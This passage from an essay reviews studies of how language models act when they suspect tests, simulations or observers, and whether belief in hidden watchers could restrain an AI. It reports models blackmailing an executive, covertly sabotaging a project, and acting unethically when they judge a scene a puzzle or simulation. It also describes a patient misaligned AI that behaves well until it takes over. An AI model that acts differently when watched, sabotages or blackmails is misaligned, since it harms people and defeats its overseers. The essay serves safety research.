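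Other experiments do suggest that the belief can make a difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. The alteration may also have disturbed other things. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, adding a note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias for almost all models. The researchers chose which prompts got the note, so the reduction doesn't come from comparing runs where the model happened to suspect a test with runs where it didn't. But the note is also a fairly obvious hint to be careful.

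### Taking the scene for a puzzle or a simulation

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that language models sometimes behave worse when they suspect their situation is artificial. This is probably the most important result in this section for anyone who hopes that an AI's doubts about whether its situation is real will protect us.

The team studied Gemini 3.1 Pro in three settings. In 400 runs, the model did office tasks in which doing the job well conflicted with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data didn't exist. In another 60, it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints and was explicitly asked not to cheat. The last 100 used a version of the blackmail scene. A second language model then read Gemini's full reasoning and judged whether Gemini had clearly recognised the situation as artificial and, if so, what it thought the situation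 was.

Overall, Gemini behaved hardly any better in the runs where it clearly recognized that the scenario was artificial, because the effect depended on what kind of scenario it thought it was in. It avoided unethical actions when it suspected a trap, and took fewer than usual when it suspected a test of its ethics. It took more when it thought it was facing a puzzle or a test of skill, apparently because it assumed that the unethical move was the intended solution. It also took more when it thought it was in a simulation or role-play with no real consequences. Sometimes it suspected a safety test and acted unethically anyway because it was focused on how clever the puzzle was.

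The team claims only an association, so seeing a puzzle may not be what causes Gemini to behave badly. Most of the clear cases were puzzles and safety tests. Few were simulations, and the team disagreed about whether one example of "simulation" reasoning really was one. The judge was another Gemini model, though GPT-5.4 gave similar verdicts on a sample. The pattern isn't universal, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved well in all three settings, but the team had seen something like it in Kimi K2.5.

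Gemini's behaviour in another experiment shows that merely suspecting a test can do little to restrain a model. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put Gemini in charge of a research project it objected to. It said it suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These results give no sign that suspicion reduced sabotage, though twenty runs are too few to show that it increased it.

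*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests, varying how the prompt described the situation. Calling it hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points in a few models, while calling it real or graded lowered compliance by 5 or 6 points. Only 21 of the 140 effects were statistically reliable, so the label made little difference to most models. The direction of the effects still fits the Gemini results, and here the experimenters varied the label themselves.

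A believer who thinks God is watching also thinks her neighbours are real. The simulation hypothesis, by contrast, suggests both that somebody may be watching and that the world is in some sense artificial. Bostrom's version doesn't excuse cruelty, because the simulated people in it have experiences like ours. But in a language model's training data, the word "simulation" appears mostly in connection with games, fiction and software testing, where people can destroy things and start again. The model may have learned to associate the word with freedom from consequences.

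Which thought matters more would depend on the kind of AI. A strict paperclip maximizer never cared about its victims, so it has no scruples to lose if it suspects they aren't real. An AI with bad goals but some decency left over from its training does. That decency might be most of what protects people, and the AI could abandon it on thinking "this is only a simulation". Anyone who wants to use Simulation Theology to restrain an AI would first have to make sure the model doesn't conclude that nothing here matters.

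### Watching a debate

A model may also change its style when it is observed without changing anything that matters. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious, in 100 sessions with five different descriptions of who was present. During a debate, the copies' vocabulary became about 25% more varied when human researchers were evaluating them, 22% when an automated auditor was, 21% when nobody was, and 18% when humans were listening without evaluating. An audience that didn't evaluate also made messages about 3% longer.

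The agents defended the same positions in every condition, with the same emotional tone. Evaluation made them use more numbered lists.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's data can't support their suggestion that models respond less to a machine observer than to a human one. Such a difference would matter a great deal if hidden observers are mostly AIs. But the automated auditor's 22% didn't differ reliably from any other figure, and the only vocabulary gap that passed their statistical correction was between 25% and 18%. A repeat of the experiment gave averages within a tenth of a point of the originals in three of the four conditions, which is closer than normal for independent runs with this much variation. The experiment also used a debate, where an agent has nothing to steal and nobody to hurt, so even a solid result would be about style rather than morals.

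### Steering models towards the cosmic host

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tried to make models take Bostrom's cosmic host into account directly. It set up six imaginary delegates with different ethical views, one of whom spoke for the host's norms, and had them rewrite a set of principles for a superintelligence. The project varied how much weight the host's delegate had. Models then read the resulting document and chose whether to put human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or the host's norms first in 30 science-fiction and mythical scenes.

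With no document, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18% of its answers. A document written for 90% credence in the host raised this to 35%, a change of about five scenes out of thirty. Claude Opus 4.6 moved by 3 points, and GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from the host. Most of the results rest on three runs per scene. A document about committing to general policies, which never mentioned aliens or simulations, moved Gemini 25 points towards the host, more than the first document did. So the idea of a powerful audience probably didn't cause the shift.

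In these scenes the host's norms conflicted with human welfare, so a model that favoured the host more often favoured humans less. Claude Opus 4.5's share of human-centred answers fell by 18 points after it read the 90% document, but nearly all of that shift went to answers that prioritised reducing suffering, and little went to answers that favoured the host.

The project also showed that a model can act on a very different probability from the one in its prompt. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro had a document that gave the host a credence of about 10%, but it argued as if the figure were 90%. In one of the two runs, it never accepted the correction and accused the other models of inventing a more comfortable text. The fault didn't recur later and may have been a quirk of that version.

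### Reasoning models give less

The models in these experiments all learned from human writing, and some of their good behaviour may be human habit. Those habits may weaken as models reason more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering, using the dictator game and several other games. In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave away 50% of its money and the reasoning model o1 gave away 42%. Giving also fell from 47% to 30% in the matching pair of models from Google, from 49% to 28% in DeepSeek's pair and from 41% to 32% in Anthropic's.

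The differences were often bigger in games where players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by betraying their partner, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 rounds and o1 in 16. Some of the paired models differ in more than how much they reason, so a test within a single model is more convincing. GPT-4o contributed to a shared pot 96% of the time when it decided in one step, and 33% of the time when it worked through 15 steps first. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to secure its own interest, which encourages not contributing.

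Even the reasoning models among these 2024 and 2025 systems gave about as much as people usually do, and nobody was watching the models. But if the trend holds, as an AI thinks more, its calculations about observers will influence it more than they do now, and the human habits that might make it respond to cues and reminders will matter less.

### From announced auditors to hidden ones

The observers in these experiments are human and nearby, and the model is told about them. A developer who writes "5%" into a prompt gives the model a credence that a misaligned AI would have to reach on its own, from an abstract argument with many counterarguments. So the audit study at best measures something like the weight *w* that a model gives to an expected punishment, not whether an AI would have a high enough *p* for that weight to matter.

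The monitoring experiments accidentally test belief in hidden observers. The message "No human will see this" rules out a compliance team, but not simulators, aliens or anything else on Bostrom's list. A model that took such beings seriously would still have had a reason to hold back. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 95% of runs with that message and DeepSeek V3.2 in 98%, so they either didn't think of other observers or gave them too little weight to change their behavior. Some Claude and GPT models did hold back, but belief in such beings isn't needed to explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suspected human testers and gave moral reasons for refusing.

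The main limit on the encouraging results is that none of these models had taken power. An auditor can catch an email agent that blackmails someone, undo the damage and replace the agent. A patient misaligned AI would behave well in front of anyone who could do that to it. After a takeover, no human could stop or replace it, and it would stand to gain a planet rather than a job handling email.

Experimenters could use existing models to test more directly how the idea of being watched by simulators affects behavior. They could assure a model that no human will look, then give it either a short argument that it is in a simulation whose creators reward restraint, or an equally long argument that they reward ruthlessness. If harmful behavior fell after the first argument and rose after the second, the model would be responding to what it thought its observers wanted. If it fell after both, any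 mention of observers would be making the model cautious. If it rose after both, the model would be responding only to the idea that its world wasn't real.
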